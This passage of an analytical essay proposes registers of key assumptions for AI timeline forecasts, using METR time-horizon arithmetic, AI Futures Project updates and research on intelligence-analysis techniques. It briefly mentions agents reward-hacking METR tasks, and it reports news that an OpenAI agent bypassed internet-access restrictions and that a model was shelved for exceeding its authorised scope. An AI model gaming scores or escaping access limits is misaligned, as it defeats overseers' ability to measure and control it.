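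Outsiders can start without any of these arrangements. All the figures behind the three ransomware entries were public, and anyone could draft similar entries for a developer's risk report and ask the developer to correct them. Even if the developer didn't reply, readers would have a list of assumptions to check against later events.

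## A register of assumptions for a timeline model

Most timeline models extend a trend until it reaches a threshold. They depend on assumptions about where the trend stands now, how fast it is rising, whether that rate will continue, and which threshold matters.

The trend that forecasters use most is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, then:

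Time left = doubling time × log2(required horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. If the present horizon is 16 hours and the required horizon is one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 125-fold, which is just under seven doublings. The table shows how many months it would take to reach that horizon, and how many to reach three working years.

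| Doubling time | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 | 25 |
| 4 months | 28 | 34 |
| 7 months | 49 | 60 |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (METR, 2026). The choice between these two rates moves the date by more than two years. Tripling the required horizon adds only about six months at the four-month rate, because it takes 1.6 more doublings.

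### What METR measures

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do many of them and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting h to 12 hours and β to 0.6 roughly fits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. With these values, the chance of success is 93% for a ten-minute task and 33% for a 40-hour one. The chance is 80% for a task of about 70 minutes, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

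People often misread the horizon as the length of time an AI system can work independently, an error METR (2026) corrects in a post on the measure's limitations. The human times come from people who know little about the project, like a new hire, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, and agents do worse on messier ones. A 2,000-hour horizon would therefore not show that AI could replace an experienced engineer for a year.

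Scoring involves judgment too. METR checks for reward hacks, runs in which an agent gets the score without properly doing the task, and human reviewers decide how to re-score them. If stronger agents find more of these tricks, the measured horizon will depend more on how reviewers score them.

### How far the starting point can move

METR (2026) published an analysis of its modelling choices in March, after fixing a mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow. The fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

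Better results can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, and when the analyst changed all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

The next table uses METR's alternative values for this model's 50% horizon, which is 11 hours 59 minutes in the standard analysis. The last column is calculated with the formula above, assuming a doubling time of four months.

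| Alternative | 50% horizon | Delay to the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7h 38m | 2.6 months |
| Use only the private tasks | 7h 11m | 3.0 months |
| Do both | 5h 20m | 4.7 months |

None of these delays is large, because halving the starting horizon adds only one doubling time to the forecast. But corrections that mostly affect recent models also lower the estimated growth rate. Suppose a 20% cut applies to the latest model's horizon but not to that of a model from two years earlier. The lower starting point delays a 28-month forecast by 1.3 months, and the slower growth brings the total delay to about three months.

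METR found that reasonable alternative curves cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% but raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. A forecaster who uses the 80% horizon might therefore have to move the forecast date earlier after switching curves.

METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Changing the task set, with no change in the AI systems, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over seven doublings, that brings the forecast date forward by almost eight months.

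The first calculation uses a horizon of 16 hours, but when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If Claude Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, the forecast date would be four months earlier.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 and now maintains the AI Futures Model. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

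The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need and how quickly it will grow, including through AI systems that help with research. They then run the model many times with values drawn from ranges that each of them chooses. From their own documents, at least four assumptions seem to be load-bearing:

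1. The time horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder.
2. The shape of the trend, meaning whether each doubling takes as long as the last or less time.
3. How much AI speeds up AI research.
4. Developers going as fast as is technically feasible.

The second assumption can matter more than the others. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28, and tripling the required horizon adds only three months. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months, whatever threshold the forecaster had chosen. An infinite horizon can't be literally true, but a forecaster might accept it as a rough way of saying that AI will eventually do tasks of any length. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than this kind of accelerating curve. The trend has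 sped up since, but a faster exponential could also explain that.

In their August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that people disagree strongly about the shape and that this can produce vastly different predictions. They also doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland names a further assumption, that training data improves as fast as algorithms do. He suspects that modelling data properly would push the dates back a little.

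### Which assumption moved which date

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's new task set and added recent models. Kokotajlo had also cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had reduced his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

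The required horizon is 2,000 hours at 80% success. Ramez Naam's November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours. Going from 4 hours to 2,000 takes nine doublings, or 36 months at the four-month rate. Comparing a 50% horizon of 16 hours with the 80% requirement would give 28 months, eight months too few.

The April post does not say how much each change contributed, but the simple formula gives a rough idea. This table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and shows the months left, counting from February 2026.

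| Doubling time | Three years required | One year required |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 68 | 59 |
| 4 months | 49 | 43 |

Kokotajlo's two changes together remove about 25 months. If we average over the two orders in which he could have made them, the faster doubling time accounts for about 17 months and the lower requirement for about 7.5. Lifland's case also suggests that the doubling time matters more, since his median moved at least as far and the post mentions no change in his required horizon.

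Even 43 months after February 2026 is September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's new median. Most of the difference probably comes from the model's assumptions that doublings get faster and that AI speeds up research. A register that recorded only the doubling time and the required horizon would omit these assumptions.

A reader of the April post asked what explained the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, and whether it came down to a few disagreements. RAND's review of AGI forecasting found that such gaps are common. In August the group published each forecaster's inputs separately, which is a good start on an answer.

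### A new yardstick in August

In the August post, Lifland and colleagues changed their dates only slightly, but they no longer relied mainly on the time horizon. They added two other ways of estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI company revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

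In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The first row of this table uses his values, and each other row changes one of them.

| Change | Months left |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
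| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic staff | 15 |
| Present uplift of 4, from an Anthropic survey in April 2026 | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound | 44 |

The forecasters prefer uplift because they are much surer of the threshold, and the second row supports this. However, they are less sure where the trend stands now, so the change of method moved much of the uncertainty from the end of the trend to its beginning. The lower bound comes from a METR study that METR thinks was biased downward, and the survey answers may be too high because employees can overestimate how much AI helps them.

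Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he supplied the guesses for all three. The forecasters admit they may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

The August post also revealed that some of the forecasters had implicitly assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, although their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for slowdowns. They agreed to make all future forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier differences between their medians may therefore have arisen partly because they were answering different questions.

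### The speed-up that the model did not expect

On 5 November 2026, METR published its findings from about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

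Five days later, the AI Futures Project calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI was now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. In August, the chance of a speed-up of that size by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. The group now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. That milestone, which is more demanding than the Automated Coder, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

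The new dates come from several methods, each with its own main assumption:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste, its judgment about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up further |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | Growth is exponential and staff judge their gains correctly |
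| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 | Automation doesn't speed itself up |
| Keep only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | The model is right apart from its unlucky parameter values |

The last assumption is questionable. If an observation falls in the most extreme 4% of a model's predictions, the model's structure may be wrong, and we could not tell from the surviving runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations but could not reach strong conclusions.

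The other weak point is the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

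Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. This could change the forecast substantially. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's own speed-up is about 1.7. If AI accounts for 30%, its speed-up is about 1.3, and the rest of the acceleration could fade when spending stops rising so quickly.

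In his reply, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks people should have updated months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying. He also warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change the date.

The episode suggests an easy way to define signposts for a timeline model. The August model already gave a probability for every speed-up that METR might find in November. The forecasters could have published a range in advance, such as the middle 90% of their predictions, and promised a review if the measurement fell outside it. They responded within five days, but readers could not have known beforehand which findings would cause a revision.

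### Do long tasks in a test mean long tasks at work?

Naam mainly questions the link between METR's tasks and real research, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, AI systems handled real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and tool errors) and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 and 41 times longer.

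In the formula, a constant 33-fold gap adds about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. But the AI Futures Project already knew that METR's tasks differ from real work, and its required horizon of a year or more presumably allows for this, so adding the full 20 months would count part of the gap twice.

The critique's more serious point is that the gap seems to be growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extended METR trend. If that continues, the doubling time is wrong for real work, and a fixed allowance for the gap can't correct it. The internal figures may understate progress, though, if staff give AI harder tasks as it improves.

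On some other tasks, horizons are longer than on METR's. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports a 50% horizon about 20 times longer for software work that is easy and cheap to check, compared with an expected gap of about fourfold. On random internal tasks at AI companies, the post estimates horizons two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. That gap is much smaller than Naam's, though he looks at 80% success. A company that can break its research into easily checked pieces might automate it much sooner than one that can't, so the required horizon depends partly on how companies organise their work.

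Critics also question how well the *AI 2027* scenario has held up. In February 2026 the group estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A critic at the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while measured uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The group replied that AI company revenue had since overtaken its prediction. By August it put the overall pace at 70–90%, and in November it calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

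Such comparisons treat the scenario as a forecast, but it was only loosely one. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The model they used at the time gave December 2028 for a similar coding milestone, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

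### As fast as technically feasible?

The August post appeared on 16 August 2026. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described a similar pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

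In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved using tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Reuters then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). By 19 November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi, *AI #195*).

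Taken literally, the condition failed because developers chose not to train as fast as they could. The effect on the date was probably small, since a two-week halt at one company delays the frontier by at most two weeks, and by less if a competitor is close behind. In November, the group worded its condition as "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which these pauses arguably satisfy. But "substantial" was undefined, so nobody could have told in September whether the condition still held.

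A shelved release is a poor signpost for this assumption because a company can still use the model itself. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models it used internally, and OpenAI could also have used GPT-6.1 Astra for research without releasing it. A pause in training is a better indicator of the pace of progress, and a cap on the computing power used to train new models would be better still.

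If every leading developer ran at two-thirds of its normal speed for a year, the horizon would double twice in that time instead of three times, and the date would move back by four months. A workable signpost could be one of the three leading developers stopping training of its most capable models for more than 30 days, or a government limiting training compute. OpenAI's August pause would not have met it, and the September pause would have met it only if it lasted more than 30 days, which outsiders could hardly check without the company's cooperation.

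The AI Futures Project also wants the condition to fail. In November it called for a pause, or at least a substantially slower pace, and its posts include several proposals for slowing the leading developers. In RAND's terms, these are shaping actions against an assumption in the project's own forecast. If governments adopted them, the forecast would look wrong to anyone who had forgotten the condition, so the register entry should record that the forecasters are trying to make the assumption false.

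### Four entries for the simple forecast

The entries below illustrate a register for the simple forecast that AI will reach a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, and so be able to automate coding, about 28 months after spring 2026. They use the same fields as the ransomware register.

| Field | Required horizon | Shape of the trend | Research speed-up | As fast as feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | A 2,000-hour horizon is enough to automate coding | Every doubling takes four months | AI's help with research does not make progress faster than the trend | Developers do not deliberately slow down |
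| Class | Step from an observation to a claim | Model structure | Model structure | Scope |
| Place in the model | Threshold | Doubling time | Doubling time | Whole calculation |
| Value used | 2,000 hours | Constant | No extra speed-up | No slowdown |
| Result under the alternative | 34 months if it takes 6,000 hours | 21 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 16 months if progress is 1.7 times as fast throughout | 32 months if all developers run at two-thirds speed for a year |
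| Evidence | Forecasters' judgment; real tasks at OpenAI and Google are much harder for AI | METR's fits up to March 2025; faster growth since | METR's assessment of Anthropic, with key evidence redacted | Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
| Chance of failure by end of 2027 | 50–75% | 40–60% | 60–85% | 25–50% |
| Signpost | AI does most coding at a leading company with a horizon below 500 hours, or still needs constant help above 2,000; an outside evaluator checks | Two doublings in a row take under three months or over six; METR tracks this once it has longer tasks | An evaluator with internal access finds a speed-up above 1.5; METR | Training stops for over 30 days at a leading developer, or a government limits compute; the forecasters check |
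| Planned response | Switch to coding uplift as the main measure | Publish dates for both shapes | Recalculate within two weeks | Publish a second date that allows for the slowdown |
| Owner | Forecasting team | Forecasting team | Forecasting team | Forecasting team |
| Last review | November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |

The chances of failure, signposts, responses and owners are invented, and the alternative results come from the formula. The signpost for research speed-up has already been triggered. Nobody can check the signpost for the shape of the trend until METR has tasks that can measure horizons well above 16 hours.

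The second and third assumptions would probably fail together, since AI that speeds up research is the main reason to expect shorter doublings. A forecaster should therefore not subtract both the 7 months and the 12 months from the 28.

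## What is known about whether listing assumptions helps

Key-assumption registers for AI risk estimates have no track record. The nearest evidence comes from assumption-based planning and the structured techniques that intelligence analysts use. It suggests that writing assumptions down makes reasoning easier to follow, but it does not show that doing so makes forecasts more accurate.

### What the developers report

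Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that even watching one plan for many years would not prove a planning method works unless a competing plan ran alongside it. An army can hardly follow two doctrines at once. They proposed a more practical test: whether planners find the method useful. They called assumption-based planning a success by that measure because the Army's doctrine and personnel planners had used it. They left its value outside the Army as an open question.

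By 2002, planners in all four American armed services and at least two foreign militaries had used assumption-based planning. This is weak evidence that the method helps. Planners may adopt a method because a respected institution offers it, or because it makes a plan easier to defend.

In his book, Dewar concedes that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented. He offers indirect evidence instead, that people using the method keep finding hidden assumptions that matter. His two cases, the manufacturer that had assumed an endless boom and the Army doctrine on long-range weapons, look weaker on closer inspection. Dewar describes the manufacturer as not entirely prepared for the downturn and not entirely surprised by it. The Army had assumed that America would keep its lead. That assumption held, and by 2002 Dewar thought it more secure than in 1987. Preparing for its failure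 may still have been wise, but the case can't show that the preparation worked.

Success stories told by a method's developers deserve less weight because the developers choose which stories to tell. Many of RAND's applications were proprietary, so outsiders can't count the ones that found nothing. There is also no comparison group. American technology shares had been falling since March 2000, so the manufacturer might have started worrying about a recession without RAND's help.

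Some apparent successes will also be due to chance. Suppose consultants apply a method to 50 plans and flag ten assumptions in each, and each assumption has a 10% chance of failing within a few years. About 50 of the 500 will fail, even if the consultants picked them at random from a longer list of equally shaky assumptions. Each failure makes a good story, and people tend to forget the other 450. A fairer record would include what happened to every assumption the consultants flagged and to the ones they considered safe.

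At a 1995 Air Force symposium on planning methods, Dewar gave the only presentation that covered its method's weaknesses. He thinks developers have a responsibility to do this because they know the limits best. He notes, for example, that his method is unlikely to find much in stable times. It should help most when the future is very uncertain, but that is also when it is hardest to tell whether a good outcome came from good planning or luck.

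### Workshops on counterterrorism

RAND also tried the method on counterterrorism, a subject on which people disagree strongly. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues report on two sets of workshops held to test whether assumption-based planning could help contentious groups debate strategies more systematically. They chose the problem because emotions and deep uncertainty make the options hard for both experts and ordinary citizens to assess.

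Arguments about AI risk have the same two features, so this is a closer parallel than most military plans. But workshops of this type can only measure the quality of a debate, not which strategy would have stopped more attacks. At best, they could show that listing assumptions helps people find where they disagree.

### Experiments with intelligence analysts

American intelligence agencies expanded their use of structured techniques after their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. A RAND report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether the techniques improved analysis. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who promoted many of the techniques, argued that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a proven flaw in human thinking and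 appears to correct it. Face validity is a reason to test a technique, but many plausible ideas fail when tested.

The few relevant experiments that Artner and colleagues describe gave mixed results. In a study published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate in one controlled experiment and had little effect in another. In 2004, the Mitre Corporation tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts score each piece of evidence against every explanation they can think of. The technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants who had never worked in intelligence. Later experiments with it, some with working analysts, have mostly been discouraging, and several found that it left judgments no better or made them worse.

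Two of the other results are more directly relevant to registers. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, ran two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one. RAND could say the same about its imagined worlds, but this defence doesn't help a forecaster who publishes a probability. In other studies, appointing a devil's advocate to attack the group's view did not reliably make people re-examine it, and sometimes left them more confident in it.

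None of these experiments tested the Key Assumptions Check, in which analysts list and challenge the premises of a judgment. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) argued that all analysts should know the basic methods of the behavioural and social sciences, partly because those methods had been rigorously evaluated. The Key Assumptions Check has had no comparable evaluation.

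### How structure can make a forecast worse

A careful procedure could reduce accuracy in at least two ways, one of which is overcorrection. Most warnings about bias assume that people are overconfident, but some people are underconfident, and the same warning makes their judgments worse.

A key-assumption register may make a well-calibrated forecaster underconfident, because it covers only ways to be wrong. The Brier score can measure the resulting loss of accuracy. It is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to events that happen 20% of the time. Their expected score is 0.16. If they raise the forecast to 35% after listing all the ways they could be wrong, their expected score rises to about 0.18.

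The second is noise, meaning random variation in people's judgments. Breaking an estimate into steps replaces one guess with several, each with its own error. Suppose a forecaster who guesses a risk directly is typically wrong by a factor of three. If they instead multiply six probabilities with unrelated errors, and each is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the product will be wrong by a factor of about 2.7, which is slightly better than the direct guess. If each is wrong by a factor of 1.7, the product will be wrong by a factor of about 3.7, which is worse. Register entries for an assumption's chance of failure and for the result under an alternative are also guesses with their own errors, which is another reason not to use them to correct the published number.

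### What 63 intelligence reports showed

Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence reports: 29 CIA assessments and 14 National Intelligence Council products, all posted in July 2014, and 20 reports from 2013 by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. They found visible signs of structured techniques in 18, two of which mentioned them only in a box or appendix. Many analysts consider the techniques too slow for short deadlines, but supporters say that using them early saves editing time later.

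Only one of the 63 reports was built around a key assumptions check. Its analysts identified four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgment. For each one, they set out the evidence on both sides, the gaps in their information, what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and any signs that it was no longer true. An appendix recorded how confident they were in each assumption, how much the conclusion depended on it, and who dissented. This is very close to a register, but it lacks signposts, responses and owners.

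Artner and colleagues judged that report effective and forward-looking, but thought it would suit officials immersed in the subject better than a senior reader who wanted one prediction. More generally, reports based on structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgments more clearly. The CIA reports that didn't use these techniques tended to predict that current trends would continue, without questioning the assumptions behind that view.

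The RAND study provides some evidence that these techniques make reports more transparent. However, three RAND researchers made the judgments, and they could usually see which reports used a technique. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that already invited several answers, which would explain part of the difference. The researchers present the study as a pilot and draw no firm conclusions about intelligence reports in general.

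They did not examine accuracy. Accuracy is hard to score because a reviewer has to know the right answer, and a careless scoring system rewards analysts who make only easy judgments. Intelligence agencies are now considering using forecasting more, which would make scoring easier. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend forecasting as an addition to existing techniques, not a replacement.

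Listing assumptions can help readers even if it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Two forecasters might both estimate a 10% risk, one because they expect slow AI progress and the other because they expect good safety measures. If progress then speeds up, a reader who knows their reasons can tell which forecast is out of date. But the evidence doesn't show that a register makes an estimate more reliable.

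### Would a register become paperwork?

Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if they become box-checking exercises. In their sample, many National Intelligence Council reports listed key assumptions near the beginning but offered no alternatives to them. One memo relied on a crucial assumption that the researchers thought was open to challenge, and they suggested that its authors should have weighed the evidence for and against it. Listing assumptions can evidently become routine without prompting anyone to question them.

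The easiest problem to fix is length. A register with 40 entries and 11 fields per entry has 440 fields to review. At five minutes each, a full review takes about 37 hours, and a team that has to do this every quarter will soon stop reading the entries. Reviewing ten entries takes about nine hours. The maintainers can list every assumption on one page, with one line each, and write full entries only for those that could change a decision. They will sometimes not write a full entry for the assumption that fails, but it will still be on the list, where an outsider can ask about it.

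It is harder to prevent teams from copying old registers, because the quickest way to produce one for a new model is to change the date on the previous one. An independent auditor could choose three of the ten entries at random and ask the team to redo the calculations with current data. If four of the ten are out of date, the auditor has an 83% chance of picking at least one of them. Maintainers could also state what has changed in each entry since the last review, since an answer of "nothing" is easy to question after a year of rapid progress. Both measures require someone outside the team who can insist on an answer, and neither stops a team from updating the numbers while keeping the old reasoning.

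False reassurance is the most worrying problem, because it could leave readers worse off than if there had been no register. A long, orderly table looks careful, so readers may trust the estimate above it more, even if the table lists serious weaknesses. The devil's advocate studies suggest that the people who write the register can be falsely reassured too, because they may feel they have dealt with an objection once they have written it down. Putting the main condition in the same sentence as the estimate should help, as should stating clearly which entries have no planned response. But nobody knows whether readers of AI estimates would lower their confidence as a result, so this objection has no adequate reply yet.

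A register also cannot list assumptions that nobody thought of. Dewar accepts that planners using assumption-based planning cannot hope to find every way a plan might fail. In his example of a restaurant dinner, a mudslide, a kitchen strike or terrorists taking over the restaurant could still ruin the plan. Showing the list to outsiders will catch some omissions, and comparing independent lists gives a rough idea of how many are left. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 load-bearing assumptions and another finds ten, with six in common, so that together they have found 16. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's assumptions, so we might guess that they found half of all the assumptions. That would make the total about 20, with four still missing.

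Ecologists use this method to count fish, but it works less well for assumptions because some are much easier to notice than others. Both reviewers tend to find the same ones, so the true number missing is probably higher than four. If everyone in the field overlooks the same assumption, the method can't detect it. The only protection is a precaution that doesn't depend on the list, such as the safety margins that nuclear regulators use.

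### A trial with AI forecasters

Artner and colleagues propose experiments that compare analysts using one technique with a control group that doesn't use it. AI forecasting would suit such experiments well, because forecasters already give probabilities and many questions about AI have clear answers within a year. The experiments should randomise whole teams, because structured techniques are supposed to improve discussion between colleagues, and Artner and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for mostly testing individuals.

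For example, the organisers could recruit 60 teams of three and randomly assign 30 of them to keep a register with up to ten entries. The other 30 would spend the same number of hours writing an ordinary explanation of their forecasts, because otherwise any benefit might come simply from spending more time on the questions. All the teams would answer the same 40 questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain score on a benchmark by June, or whether a developer will pause training for more than 30 days.

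Some questions could have answers that already exist but are not public, such as the results of an outside group's unpublished tests. These would give the organisers early scores, and they resemble the many real AI risk questions about what a current model can do.

The organisers would first compare the groups' accuracy, measured by the Brier score. They should also check calibration, by seeing whether events that teams rated at about 20% happen about 20% of the time, because this would reveal overcorrection. If teams' average scores typically vary by 0.04, the organisers would need about 28 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.03. To detect half that improvement they would need about 112 in each group, so a trial of 60 teams could easily miss a small but real benefit.

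The second comparison would be how quickly teams update. Midway through the year, the organisers could send every team the same new finding, such as an audit showing that a benchmark has faulty tests, and record how long each team takes to revise the affected forecasts. Measuring speed alone could reward teams that overreact, so the organisers should also send a dramatic-sounding announcement that is irrelevant to all the questions. A good register should make teams respond faster to the finding without making them more likely to respond to the announcement.

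The third comparison would test whether outsiders can find the weak point in an estimate. In a separate exercise, the organisers would give every team a background document with one false assumption planted in it, perhaps a growth rate calculated from a flawed set of tasks, and each team would use it to write up an estimate. Outside reviewers would then have half an hour to name the assumption most likely to overturn the estimate. If 40% of reviewers found the planted error in ordinary explanations and 65% found it in registers, about 60 reviews per group would usually be enough to show the difference. Two reviewers per team would provide that many, though a few more would be safer because two reviews of the same write-up are not fully independent.

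The reviewers should also say how much they trust each estimate before and after reading the explanation or the register, which would directly test for false reassurance. If reviewers trust an estimate more after reading a register with a serious error they didn't notice, the critics are right about the most important point.

The trial would be moderately expensive. Paying 180 participants $50 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $360,000, before the cost of organisers and reviewers. The trial would still leave two large gaps. One-year questions can't show whether a register improves an estimate for 2070, and planted errors can't show whether a register exposes errors that nobody has thought of. Another weakness is that the exercise would be new to the participants. The organisers could address this by paying some teams to keep their registers for a second year. Copying would then begin to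 show, and the organisers could count the entries in which only the date had changed.
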